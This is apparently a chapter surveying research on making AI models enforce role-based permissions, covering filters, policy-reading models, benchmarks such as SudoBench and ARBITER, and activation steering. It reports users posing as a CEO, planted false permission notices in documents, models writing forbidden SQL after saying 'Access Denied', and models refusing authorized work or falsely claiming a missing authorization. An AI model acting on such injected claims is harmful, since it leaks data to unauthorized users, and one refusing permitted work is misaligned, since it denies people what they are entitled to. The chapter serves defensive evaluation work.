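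Getting the age right doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent's, and the system didn't alert the parent. Longer conversations on other accounts didn't trigger an alert either.

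### Vetted access for professionals

The students in the cyber-defence competition were telling the truth, but the models could not verify it. Vetted-access programmes verify users outside the conversation. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that its models' trained refusals and its automated classifiers can get in the way of legitimate security work. Users who pass an identity check face fewer of these interruptions and don't have to convince the model that their work is legitimate.

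In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a version of GPT-5.4, introduced with the expansion, that refuses less and can help analyse compiled software without its source code. The customer's verified identity determines whether they may use this version. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Mythos, which has looser filters, and with its scheme for vetted biologists. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

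Proof of identity alone is weak evidence of someone's job. A passport shows a name and date of birth, but not whether the holder defends a hospital's network. The programme therefore has several tiers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that customers can reach higher ones by giving further evidence that they are legitimate defenders. Providing that evidence takes effort, so a vetted programme will reject or deter some people who deserve access, such as a student or a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project.

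A wrong approval could do more damage than a wrong age prediction, because the person gets help with attacks that the ordinary product would block. A criminal could steal a vetted account, and a real security professional could misuse one. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to vetted users, and Axios notes that the company combines verification with monitoring. A company can also request access for a whole team, and OpenAI then relies on that company to remove the account of anyone who leaves the team.

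## How a filter applies different rules to different users

Even when users' roles are verified, a filter can't treat them differently until someone decides what each role may read. A hospital might decide that its assistant can give detailed dosing advice to nurses but not to billing clerks. The developer then has to put that decision into a form the filter can apply, such as a number for each role or a page of instructions for a second language model.

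### A threshold for each role

Many filters start with a classifier that reads the request x and the draft answer y. For each content category c, such as drug dosing, it returns a score s_c(x, y) between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold τ(c, r) for each category c and role r, and the filter blocks the answer if

s_c(x, y) > τ(c, r).

Suppose a nurse and a billing clerk both ask how much morphine is safe after an operation, and the draft answer scores 0.55 for drug dosing. The filter shows the answer to the nurse, whose threshold is 0.8, but blocks it for the clerk, whose threshold is 0.4.

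The nurse needn't have the higher threshold in every category. For unpaid invoices, the clerk's might be 0.9 and the nurse's 0.3. With eight categories and ten roles, the developer has eighty thresholds to set, and each involves a tradeoff between false permits and false denials. For example, raising the clerk's dosing threshold to 0.6 would let the morphine answer through, along with every other answer that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

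The score depends on the kind of content rather than the particular record. A medication summary requested by a nurse scores the same whether it is about a patient on the nurse's ward or the nurse's neighbour, so no threshold can allow one and block the other.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that scores severity from 0 to 100 and blocks at 20 in a strict setting, 40 in a moderate one and 60 in a loose one. The researchers intended the settings for different online platforms, but a hospital could give clerks the strict setting and nurses the loose one. They also tested whether existing filters can be adjusted this way, using 4,000 items that human annotators sorted into five levels of severity.

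Ding and colleagues measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Recall (R) is the share of items needing a block that the filter blocks, and precision (P) is the share of its blocks that are correct. On user prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0% in the strict setting to 67.1% in the loose one, even though they chose a new threshold for each setting. Some of this drop occurs because half the items count as unsafe in the strict setting but only a quarter do in the loose one, which lowers F1 even if the filter's error rates stay the same. But FlexGuard lost only 5.7 points on the same items.

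The difference probably comes from what the scores measure. A classifier trained only to separate safe text from unsafe text can assign a mild violation a 99% probability of being unsafe, so its scores may not rank mild cases below severe ones. FlexGuard's training data included severity scores. A developer who wants to give nurses a higher threshold should therefore check that higher scores indicate more sensitive content, not just a higher probability of a violation.

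### Thresholds learned from a user's feedback

Software can also learn thresholds from the user's reactions. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which hides hateful social-media comments according to each reader's tolerance. It keeps ten thresholds per user, for dimensions such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. New users start with the population's median values.

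If a user flags a comment whose severity s is below the current threshold t, PRISM lowers the threshold to

(1 − α)t + αs.

If the user leaves up a comment that scores more than 0.1 above the threshold, the same formula raises the threshold. The learning rate α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 by the hundredth rating, so early ratings move the threshold most. For example, if a new user with an insult threshold of 0.5 flags a comment that scores 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.41. After a hundred ratings, the same flag would lower it only to 0.47.

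PRISM uses models as well as arithmetic to apply these thresholds. One model translates the thresholds into phrases such as "extremely sensitive" and passes these phrases to between one and three models with specialist instructions. One of these might be told to analyse the comment as a linguist would. Another model combines their analyses into a decision.

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,702 judgments by 100 people who had rated comments for an existing dataset. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable comments, was 81.5%, against 61.8% for a single rule applied to everyone. A single model that received the same user profile reached 74.5%, so personalisation accounts for more of the gain than using a team of models. PRISM missed only 2 of the 752 comments that the raters considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 that they considered acceptable.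 This over-filtering could be slow to correct because readers can't react to comments they never see.

This method suits preferences because readers know best what offends them. It would work poorly for permissions because a sales representative who sees a bonus figure has no reason to flag it, and under PRISM's rule, each unflagged figure could raise the threshold for the next one. Even for offensive content, Gajewska and colleagues would keep the platform's basic safety rules and leave only borderline cases to personal settings.

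### Policies that a model reads at run time

A written policy can express rules that a threshold can't, such as "clerks may explain an invoice but not the treatment behind it". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safeguard, a model that reads a developer's policy along with the text to check and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the policy that the labellers followed. With Safeguard, the developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without the retraining that Fable 5's biology classifier needed.

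OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform Safeguard, and that running Safeguard on everything is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For its own products, the company uses small classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. Even so, its internal version of Safeguard and related safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

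OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples close to the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 work best. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy.

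These limits matter for a company with many roles, because a document covering every role and category would soon exceed 600 tokens. To avoid this, the application can use ordinary code to look up the user's role and send the model only the policy for that role. The model then judges the text without having to work out who is asking or which rules apply.

Someone still has to write each policy and keep it up to date. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) at Uber had a language model draft a list of allowed requests based on an assistant's code, tools and instructions. They then ran the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, and added legitimate requests that the draft had missed. An allowlist alone blocked too much because nobody can list every legitimate request, so they combined it with a blocklist.

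In tests by Pal and colleagues, this filter approved 4.7% of the requests and responses it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a generic language-model filter. The "persona" in the name is the assistant's job, such as booking rides, so the rules are the same for every user. A company could write a similar pair of lists for each role, but the researchers didn't test that.

A model may also apply the same policy differently from one run to the next. Jing and colleagues used three random seeds to repeat their test, which keeps the actions fixed and varies the evidence of permission. When asked for a direct verdict, Qwen3.5-9B approved 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 authorized actions in the three runs, and 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden ones, so a single run could have shown no false permits.

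Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request under the formal policies, which eliminated Qwen's single false permit but raised false denials from 10 to 181.

### Exceptions and conditions

Real policies usually have rules with exceptions, which can have their own exceptions. A company might forbid disclosing pay except to payroll staff, but forbid payroll staff from seeing directors' pay unless they are working on the annual audit. Before a model can apply such a policy, it has to determine which rules activate or override others.

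In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. They wrote three policies for each conversation and asked models to list every rule the conversation violated.

At the lowest level, the model can judge each rule separately. In one conversation, about a start-up that wants to store voice recordings from people's homes, the chatbot violated six of the policy's 17 rules. Most of the other rules cover related subjects that never come up, such as scraping recordings from websites.

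The middle level adds exceptions, which can excuse an apparent violation, and conditions, which can make otherwise acceptable behaviour a violation. In one example, a rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance on using someone's social-media posts isn't legal advice. An exception waives that rule when the user is under deadline pressure, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. A separate condition requires written consent if the user describes the work as research and asks about location data.

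The top level keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in invented terminology, so that a model can't fall back on familiar ideas about safety. These are the shares of cases in which three of the models found exactly the right set of violated rules:

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
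| GPT-OSS Safeguard (120B) | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the ten general models on the benchmark's main measure, which gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set slightly more often at the lowest and highest levels. Newer models may do better on all three measures.

Finding the exact set of rules gets harder as policies get longer. The average policy has 16 rules at the lowest level, 29 at the middle level and 33 at the top. A model that judged each rule independently with 96% accuracy would get every rule right 52% of the time at the lowest level, 31% at the middle and 26% at the top. The first two figures are close to GPT-5.5's scores, so length alone could account for much of its drop between those levels. Length alone can't account for the drop at the top level, because 26% is about twice GPT-5.5's actual score there.

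Exceptions make up about a fifth of the rules at the middle level but are the largest source of errors for most models. According to Zhang and colleagues, a common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase resembles its trigger, while missing other context that rules it out. In a role-based policy, this mistake could reveal directors' pay to a clerk who merely mentions the audit. At the top level, conditions cause more of the errors. In one case, GPT-5.5 reported the conditions themselves as violated instead of using them to decide whether other rules were.

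Safeguard's score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, already grouped with its related rules. Checking an average policy this way takes 29 separate judgments, which adds computation, and someone has to work out in advance which rules are related. Ordinary code can handle exceptions that depend only on the user's role. For example, it can use the sign-in record to resolve "except payroll staff" and leave the model to judge whether the answer discloses pay.

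SafePyramid covers subjects such as privacy and fraud rather than workplace permissions, and language models wrote its conversations and policies. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels, but nobody measured how well people would do at the task. Similar mistakes do occur with real permissions. In tests by Jing and colleagues, Safeguard refused an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself. The rules let anyone who submits a claim edit it, and let anyone who can edit a claim view it, but Safeguard did not combine the two rules.

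### Block, redact, summarise or rewrite

So far, the filter has only shown or blocked an answer, but it can also change it. Suppose an assistant drafts this reply about sick leave: "Absence in the Leeds office rose from 31 to 45 days in March. Priya Shah took 14 of them for stress." For a user who may see office totals but not personal details, the filter could do any of the following:

| Action | What the user reads |
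|---|---|
| Block | "I can't share that information." |
| Redact | "Absence in the Leeds office rose from 31 to 45 days in March. [Removed] took 14 of them for [removed]." |
| Summarise | "Absence in the Leeds office rose by about 45% in March." |
| Rewrite | "The Leeds office had fewer staff available in March, so plan for extra cover." |

Blocking is the easiest to get right, but it withholds the office totals that the user is allowed to see. Redacting requires the filter to find the exact words to remove, including a medical reason phrased in an unusual way.

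A model that summarises or rewrites text can introduce mistakes or keep a detail it should have dropped, so the developer should run the filter again on the new version. A developer who uses scores can assign an action to each range, such as redacting between 0.4 and 0.7 and blocking above 0.7.

Many assistants show words as the model produces them, which makes all four actions harder. Waiting for the whole answer before filtering it delays the response. A filter that checks the text as it appears can stop the answer partway, but in the Leeds example Priya Shah's name would reach the screen before the reason for her absence. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026), a proposal for a filter linked to the user's identity, suggests that a mid-size company start by enforcing roles. Cutting off answers and redacting selected passages come later, on the way to the level it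 recommends for regulated institutions.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues for changing online content to suit each reader instead of suppressing it for everyone, since people differ in what they find harmful. Readers who choose such a filter know it is on, but an employee whose company has configured one may not, and could mistake a trimmed report for a complete one. A visible note that the filter removed something would prevent that, but it would also reveal that the withheld material exists.

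### One question and two absence reports

Sounil Yu, in *One-size-fits-all AI guardrails do not work in the enterprise*, gives a hypothetical example in which neither user should be blocked. A human-resources (HR) leader and an HR data analyst can both open the company's employee records, and each asks an assistant to summarise absence trends over the past six months. If the assistant checks only whether they may open the records, both get the same report, which might name employees or quote medical notes.

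Yu proposes persona-based access control, in which the answer also depends on the user's responsibilities and current work. The HR leader and the analyst each get a report that names no one. The HR leader, who looks after staff well-being, learns that medical leave rose by 17% in one region, mainly in customer-facing jobs and most often because of stress. The analyst, who works on performance figures, learns that absence rose by 7% over the quarter, with the largest increase in operations.

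The proposal makes most sense where permissions are broader than people's needs. Permission to open the records system covers everything in it, and an assistant can combine thousands of records into a new paragraph that nobody has set permissions for. The company could prepare a separate view of the data for each job, but it would have to predict what people will ask. A filter can check whatever answer the model produces and log what it removes.

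But the analyst can still open the records and read the medical notes. The filter protects against accidental exposure, which is useful when the analyst only wanted a trend. If the analyst doesn't need medical notes at all, the company should also remove permission to read that field, and attribute-based access control can already restrict access this way. Yu gives no figures for how often a persona-based filter would choose the wrong version.

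Yu co-founded Knostic, which sells controls of this kind, and TechRadar published the article as an outside contribution. Knostic's own guide is more cautious in places. Milovanovic's *Know your Access Controls* defines a persona as a combination of role, context, intent and behaviour. In its example, payroll data is available only to someone doing a performance review, during business hours and on a secure device. A program can check the time and the device, but it usually has to infer the purpose from the conversation, and a user who knows the rule can mention a performance review.

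Milovanovic also warns that these policies take careful modelling and can slow a system down, and recommends ordinary role-based control for stable HR and finance systems, the setting of Yu's example. The guide presents Knostic's product as an addition to existing permissions. It abbreviates the approach as "PBAC", which can also stand for policy-based or purpose-based access control, so a buyer should ask which one a product provides.

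### ARBITER: a role-aware filter in five stages

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built and tested a complete system that filters by role. It answers questions from a collection of documents, using models small enough to run on a company's own computers. Each question goes through five stages:

1. An input filter, which is a language model with a prompt describing the roles, decides whether the question suits the user's role.
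2. The system adds the role to the question and retrieves documents with similar text. This makes suitable documents more likely to come up but doesn't exclude the others, so it is weaker than a permission check.
3. The main model writes an answer from the retrieved documents and its own knowledge.
4. A smaller model compares the answer with the documents, and the system replaces unsupported claims with a stock reply.
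5. An output filter checks the answer against the user's role.

Company data is rarely available for research, so Lorenzo and colleagues used the fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons* instead. The documents describe 603 spells, and the roles are character classes such as wizard and cleric, each of which can cast only certain spells. Of the 389 test questions, the system should block 261 and answer 128.

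Lorenzo and colleagues also tested a static filter, which passes a document to the main model only if the user's class exactly matches one of the document's labels. With Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER reached an F1 of 89%, against 93% for the static filter. They describe the two as close, but converting precision and recall into counts shows a larger difference. ARBITER's recall of 0.91 means that it blocked about 238 of the 261 forbidden questions and let 23 through. Its precision of 0.87 means that it also blocked about 35 permitted questions.

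| System | Forbidden questions let through (of 261) | Permitted questions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, Qwen2.5-14B | about 23 (9%) | about 35 (27%) |
| ARBITER, Llama 3.1 8B | about 18 (7%) | about 81 (63%) |
| Static filter, Qwen2.5-14B | about 5 (2%) | about 32 (25%) |

With the same model, ARBITER made over four times as many false permits as the static filter, and slightly more false denials. Llama 3.1 let fewer forbidden questions through but blocked most of the permitted ones.

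The two filters in ARBITER also seem to miss some of the same questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, the input filter alone let through 40% of the forbidden questions and the output filter alone 13%. If their errors were independent, about 14 forbidden questions would get past both, but about 23 did. Some overlap is expected because both filters run on the same model.

Lorenzo and colleagues trace the errors of exact matching to the steps around the match. The search sometimes misses a relevant document because its text isn't similar enough to the question, so a user with the right role gets no proper answer. The main model can also fail to follow its instructions and describe a forbidden spell from its training data, since the game's rules are widely available online. A company's bonus figures aren't public, so a model that never received them couldn't reveal them this way. The test therefore probably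 overstates how often a static filter would leak private data.

The spell test may also make ARBITER look better than it is. The input filter is prompted to judge which roles might plausibly ask a question, and then whether the user has one of them. That works tolerably for spells, because wizards mostly ask about wizard spells. In an office, a sales representative might well ask about the managers' bonuses, whether or not they are allowed to see them. Some of the examples also look wrong. One marks the spell Lightning Bolt as forbidden to sorcerers, who can cast it under the game's published rules. If the test set contains many such labels, the counts are less reliable than they appear.

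The test covered only yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't show how well such a system would redact a document or write two versions of an absence report. The models had also probably learned from public text which classes cast which spells. They couldn't have learned who may see what at a particular company, so a filter there would depend entirely on the role descriptions the company wrote.

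## Models told or trained to enforce permissions themselves

A developer could have the main model enforce permissions instead of using filters. The application would pass the model the user's verified role with the question, and the model would answer or decline. This is simpler than ARBITER's five stages, and a large model may interpret requests more accurately than a small filter. But the model also needs the company's rules, from training examples or its prompt, and has to apply them correctly.

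### Learning permissions from examples

Almheiri and colleagues taught models by example, using two invented companies with 20 roles each. In one, the chief executive supervises the other 19 directly. In the other, four department managers report to the chief executive and supervise three or four people each. Under the inheritance rule, the IT manager may make any request the IT staff may make, as well as the manager's own, but none of the finance department's.

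The researchers then built two datasets of requests tied to particular roles. For the "repurposed" dataset, they took general instructions from a public collection, grouped them by similarity and assigned each group to a role. For the synthetic dataset, they had GPT-4.1 mini write requests to suit each job. The models received no written rules in either case. They trained on 6,000 examples, each with a role, a request and the right decision, and had to infer the rules from these.

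Some of the models were BERT-family classifiers, an older type of language model that labels text instead of writing it. Others were ordinary language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version of each of these to output only a decision and another to write either a full answer or a refusal.

Each test set had 1,000 requests, half of them authorized. Of the other 500, 300 came from existing roles that lacked permission for the request, 100 came from roles that don't exist in the company, and 100 had a malformed role name, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2". The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among six models of each kind.

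| Data and type of model | False permits | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Repurposed: BERT classifiers | 18.3–58.1% | 4.0–6.6% |
| Repurposed: larger models that only decide | 20.0–31.0% | 5.2–11.5% |
| Repurposed: larger models that write the answer | 24.0–34.0% | 16.7–23.3% |
| Synthetic: BERT classifiers | 27.9–77.1% | 3.5–7.1% |
| Synthetic: larger models that only decide | 25.2–34.3% | 2.0–4.3% |
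| Synthetic: larger models that write the answer | 30.0–50.0% | 5.3–14.7% |

Even the best classifier granted 18.3% of the requests it should have denied. Asking a model to write the answer as well mostly made it worse at deciding whether to grant the request. The lowest false permit rate was higher on the synthetic requests, even though they fit the job titles. Results also varied widely: the 25.2% in the table is an average over several training runs and both companies, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

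These false permit rates match the models' errors on the 300 requests from existing roles, so they seem to leave out the other 200. Most models rejected nearly all the requests from outside roles, but every model accepted at least a third of the requests with damaged role names. Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate model on the synthetic data, accepted 68.5% of them. An application that takes the role from the sign-in record should rarely produce a damaged name. If it did, a few lines of code that check the name against a list would deny the request every time.

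Users can also try to persuade such a model to allow unauthorized requests. Almheiri and colleagues began such requests with openings like "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this:". A small Llama model rejected 70% of them, and 87% after training on similar openings.

The tests date from July 2025, and larger or newer models might learn the pattern better. They would still store the permissions in their weights, so changing what a role may ask for would require new examples and more training. Almheiri and colleagues didn't test roles added or changed after training.

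*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) reports a stronger result from training. On its test sets, the model's accuracy on questions outside the user's permission fell to near 0. Some of the questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general subjects, where guessing would get about a quarter right, so the model was withholding answers rather than guessing wrong. However, exam questions divide neatly by subject, and companies often give different permissions to two people who ask about the same subject.

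### Database permissions written into the prompt

If the prompt states the permission rules, editing the prompt changes them immediately. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with databases, where permissions are exact. A user asks a question in English, and the model either refuses or writes a query in SQL, the standard database query language.

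Each database has four roles. The first can read everything. The second can read only some of the tables. The third can open every table but sees only certain columns, so that names or financial figures stay hidden. The fourth can read a few tables without sensitive data. If user u may read the tables T_u, and within each table t the columns C_u(t), then a query y is allowed when

tab(y) ⊆ T_u, and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t in y.

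Here tab(y) is the set of tables the query uses, and col(y, t) is the set of columns it uses from table t. A user who can open the student table but not its email column should get a refusal when asking for a student's email address. A program applied this rule to about 55,000 questions to produce the correct decisions.

Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, one model reads the policy, decides whether to allow the request and writes the query in a single step. In the second, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and another checks the query against it. The third uses a model fine-tuned on examples of policies, questions and correct decisions. They scored each design's refusals by F1. Each cell below gives the score for databases from the Spider collection, then the score for BIRD, whose databases are more complex.

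| Model | One step | Separate checker | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.7% / 70.1% | 87.7% / 85.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 83.2% / 75.7% | 88.3% / 85.1% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% / 63.3% | 87.1% / 83.9% | 87.8% / 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9% / 55.2% | 87.4% / 81.6% | 93.3% / 66.3% |

The separate checker helped every model, but much of the improvement seems to come from using a good checker. GPT-4o mini apparently checked the queries of all four models in these tests. When Mistral checked its own Spider queries, F1 was only 66.1%, with a precision of 50.4%. That is no better than refusing every request, which would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7% if half the requests were unauthorized.

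Fine-tuning produced the best score on Spider, the collection used for training. On BIRD, the fine-tuned models scored about as well as a model that refused every request would if half the requests were unauthorized. They may have learned patterns specific to Spider's databases and policies rather than how to interpret permissions in general. A company would have to retest a fine-tuned model on each new database.

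Some of the errors would be easy to miss in a demonstration. One policy let a user see employee and department names but not salaries. When the user asked for average salaries, the single-step model wrote the query, while the checker detected the salary column and refused. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. A person would read that reply as a refusal, but a program that extracts and runs the SQL would fetch the data.

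Long policies made all three designs less reliable. Klisura and colleagues sorted BIRD's policies into three groups, averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. They call the false permit rate "leakage".

| Design | Short policies: F1, leakage | Medium policies: F1, leakage | Long policies: F1, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one step with worked examples | 80.9%, 12.8% | 71.1%, 22.8% | 63.0%, 19.2% |
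| GPT-4o mini with a separate checker | 90.4%, 5.5% | 78.7%, 17.3% | 69.0%, 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 76.9%, 8.0% | 66.0%, 20.0% | 54.8%, 40.0% |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With long policies, the separate checker has a recall of 97.4%, which would leave a false permit rate of 2.6%, yet its leakage is 33.0%. The fine-tuned model's F1 on long policies is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. The trend is clearer than the exact values, since F1 falls with each increase in policy length for all three designs. A real company's policy could easily be longer than 22,700 characters.

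Klisura and colleagues also used OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark of workplace requests, in which the model must grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. Its harder levels combine three or five permissions that may conflict. GPT-4o mini's average F1 across the three answers was 28.8% at the easiest level and 19.5% at the hardest. A separate checking step raised these scores to 37.9% and 25.3%. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 33%. Without the checking step, the model never correctly granted full access at the two harder levels, so many of its errors restricted people who had permission. These low scores may also mean that some of the benchmark's answers are debatable.

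All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, July 2026) found the same weakness in many later systems. Many that write good queries when they can use the whole database did much worse once roles limited what they could read, because they often broke the access rules. Open-weight models had the most trouble.

### A newer model making one decision at a time

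Jing and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for letting a model make access decisions. In their October 2026 test on formal policies, Qwen3.5-27B had a false permit rate of 0.2% and a false denial rate of 1.3%. Its one false permit let a user view a folder when he owned only a document inside it.

The same model also got all 160 decisions right in a set of everyday scenarios written in plain English, such as refunds and the handover of a patient's care. OpenAI's Safeguard did too, despite many false denials under the formal policies. A model can apparently do very well on one kind of rule and poorly on another, so a company would need to test it on rules like its own.

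A model's decisions also depend on how the application asks for them. Qwen3.5-27B wrote out its reasoning before deciding in the results above. With that switched off, it allowed one, none and two of the 80 forbidden actions in three runs, and denied six or seven of the 80 authorized ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never allowed more than 14 forbidden actions when asked directly for a verdict, but it allowed 74, 60 and 80 when the researchers used the yes-or-no check that comes with NeMo Guardrails.

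Qwen3.5-27B is larger and newer than the models that Almheiri and colleagues trained, and unlike them, it was given the rules in its prompt. The tests don't show how much each difference contributed to the results. Some of the formal policies are public examples that may have been in the model's training data. The model was also told to make a permission decision, whereas an assistant working on a longer task may have to recognize without prompting that one is needed.

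### SudoBench: one field changes the right answer

Siu and colleagues, whose audit found software that never gives the model the user's identity, also measured what models do with that information when they have it. Their benchmark, SudoBench, has 135 pairs of scenarios at an invented consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same request, document and target file, but differ in one field supplied by the surrounding software, which reverses the right answer.

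In one pair, the user asks the assistant to complete the tasks in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. In the first half, a line above the memo says the author is a verified employee, so the assistant should send the list. In the second, the line names an outsider whose identity the software couldn't verify, so the assistant shouldn't send it.

A third of the pairs work like this. In another third, the user asks for something directly, and the user's own permissions change between the two halves of the pair. In the final third, the memo comes from a verified colleague in both halves, but the listed permissions cover the task in only one. These pairs test whether a model treats a trusted author as proof of permission.

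A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorized half and doesn't act in the unauthorized half, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If the software leaves out the field that determines authorization, the model receives the same input in both halves. If it then acts with probability p in each half, independently, it passes by chance with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

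Siu and colleagues tested ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages below show how the results changed as the models received more information. In the last row, the software also blocks every unauthorized action.

| What the model receives | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions not completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
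| Neither authors nor permissions | 59.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Verified authors | 45.5% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Permissions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Both | 14.5% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| Both, with unauthorized actions blocked | 0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

Telling the models about authors and permissions cut the false permit rate from about 60% to 14.5%, but barely changed how often they failed to complete authorized actions.

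This is why blocking every unauthorized action raises the final score only to 63%. The check runs when the model tries to use a tool, so it can stop a forbidden email but cannot make the model send a permitted one. With the check in place, giving the model the extra information raised the average share of authorized actions completed only from 61.0% to 62.9%, although Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 31.9% to 60.0%.

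In an audit of 500 failures on authorized requests, 22% were refusals in which the model objected that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorization was missing when the software had not reported one missing. With full information, 15% of failures were not refusals but runs that reached the five-turn limit, sometimes after the model tried to read a file that the test didn't provide. Excluding runs that hit the limit raises completion to 66.7%.

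Some of the remaining refusals may not be mistakes. SudoBench assumes that a verified colleague may give the assistant work through a document, so it counts checking with the user first as a failure. Some companies would prefer the assistant to check before it emails a client list on the basis of a memo. This objection doesn't apply to the pairs in which the user asks directly, and the models often failed to act in those too.

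Individual models varied widely around these averages. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98% to 100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but also carried out 68% of unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance, getting both halves right in 64.4% of pairs. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) likewise found that a model's general ability doesn't predict how well it obeys permissions stated in its prompt. A more capable model therefore still needs to be tested on permissions.

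For two-thirds of the pairs, the blocking check is easy to build because a program can look up the action in a list of permissions. It is harder to build when the answer depends on who wrote the memo, because the software would have to trace which text led the model to act. Siu and colleagues treat the perfect check in those cases as an upper limit. Documents can also contain false permission notices. Models with full information followed planted notices in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed one, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed nine of 15 notices that falsely granted a permission.

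More recent models may do better at both halves, but no model can act on a permission change it doesn't learn about. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studied agents that lose a permission partway through a task, in tests that included Claude Fable. Across 36 cases without extra protection, 18 ended in an unauthorized action when the permission disappeared without notice, and none did when the agent received notice. The system has to send that notice before the agent acts.

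### Steering a model's activations by permission

Rules in a prompt are part of the same input as everything the user types. Two research teams have instead tried to apply permissions inside the model, by changing its activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Such methods work only if the company can read and alter the activations, so the company usually has to run the model itself.

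Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that the same question produces different activations when the model processes it under different permissions. For each department, they average the activations from a set of sample questions. This average, c_p for permission p, serves as an anchor. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the new activations h are from the anchor for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, it refuses. In between, the system changes the activations to

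h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h),

where the sum runs over the departments j that the user has no permission for. The first added term pulls the activations towards the user's own anchor, and the second pushes them away from the others. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, because stronger pulls made the writing worse.

A January 2026 test of the method, AAAC, used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions about five departments of an invented company. AAAC's "violation rate" was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt stated the rules. This rate measures how often restricted terms appear in the output, not how many requests the model wrongly answered, so it is not a false permit rate. It also leaves little room for improvement, because the models scored only 2.5% to 4.7% with no permission rules.

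The results against users who pretend to have another role are more informative. These attempts succeeded about 90% of the time without rules, 28% to 31% with rules in the prompt, and 8% to 10% with AAAC. The reduction is large, but Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions and note that users can gather information over several turns. They also used another language model to judge the answers.

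In May 2026, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, described a method that learns the change from examples. They first compared a model's activations with and without a system prompt that states the user's permission. The differences were concentrated in very few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 activations per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT therefore adjusts only a small part of the activations. It computes z = Rh, where the learned matrix R picks out the relevant directions, and replaces h with

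h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z).

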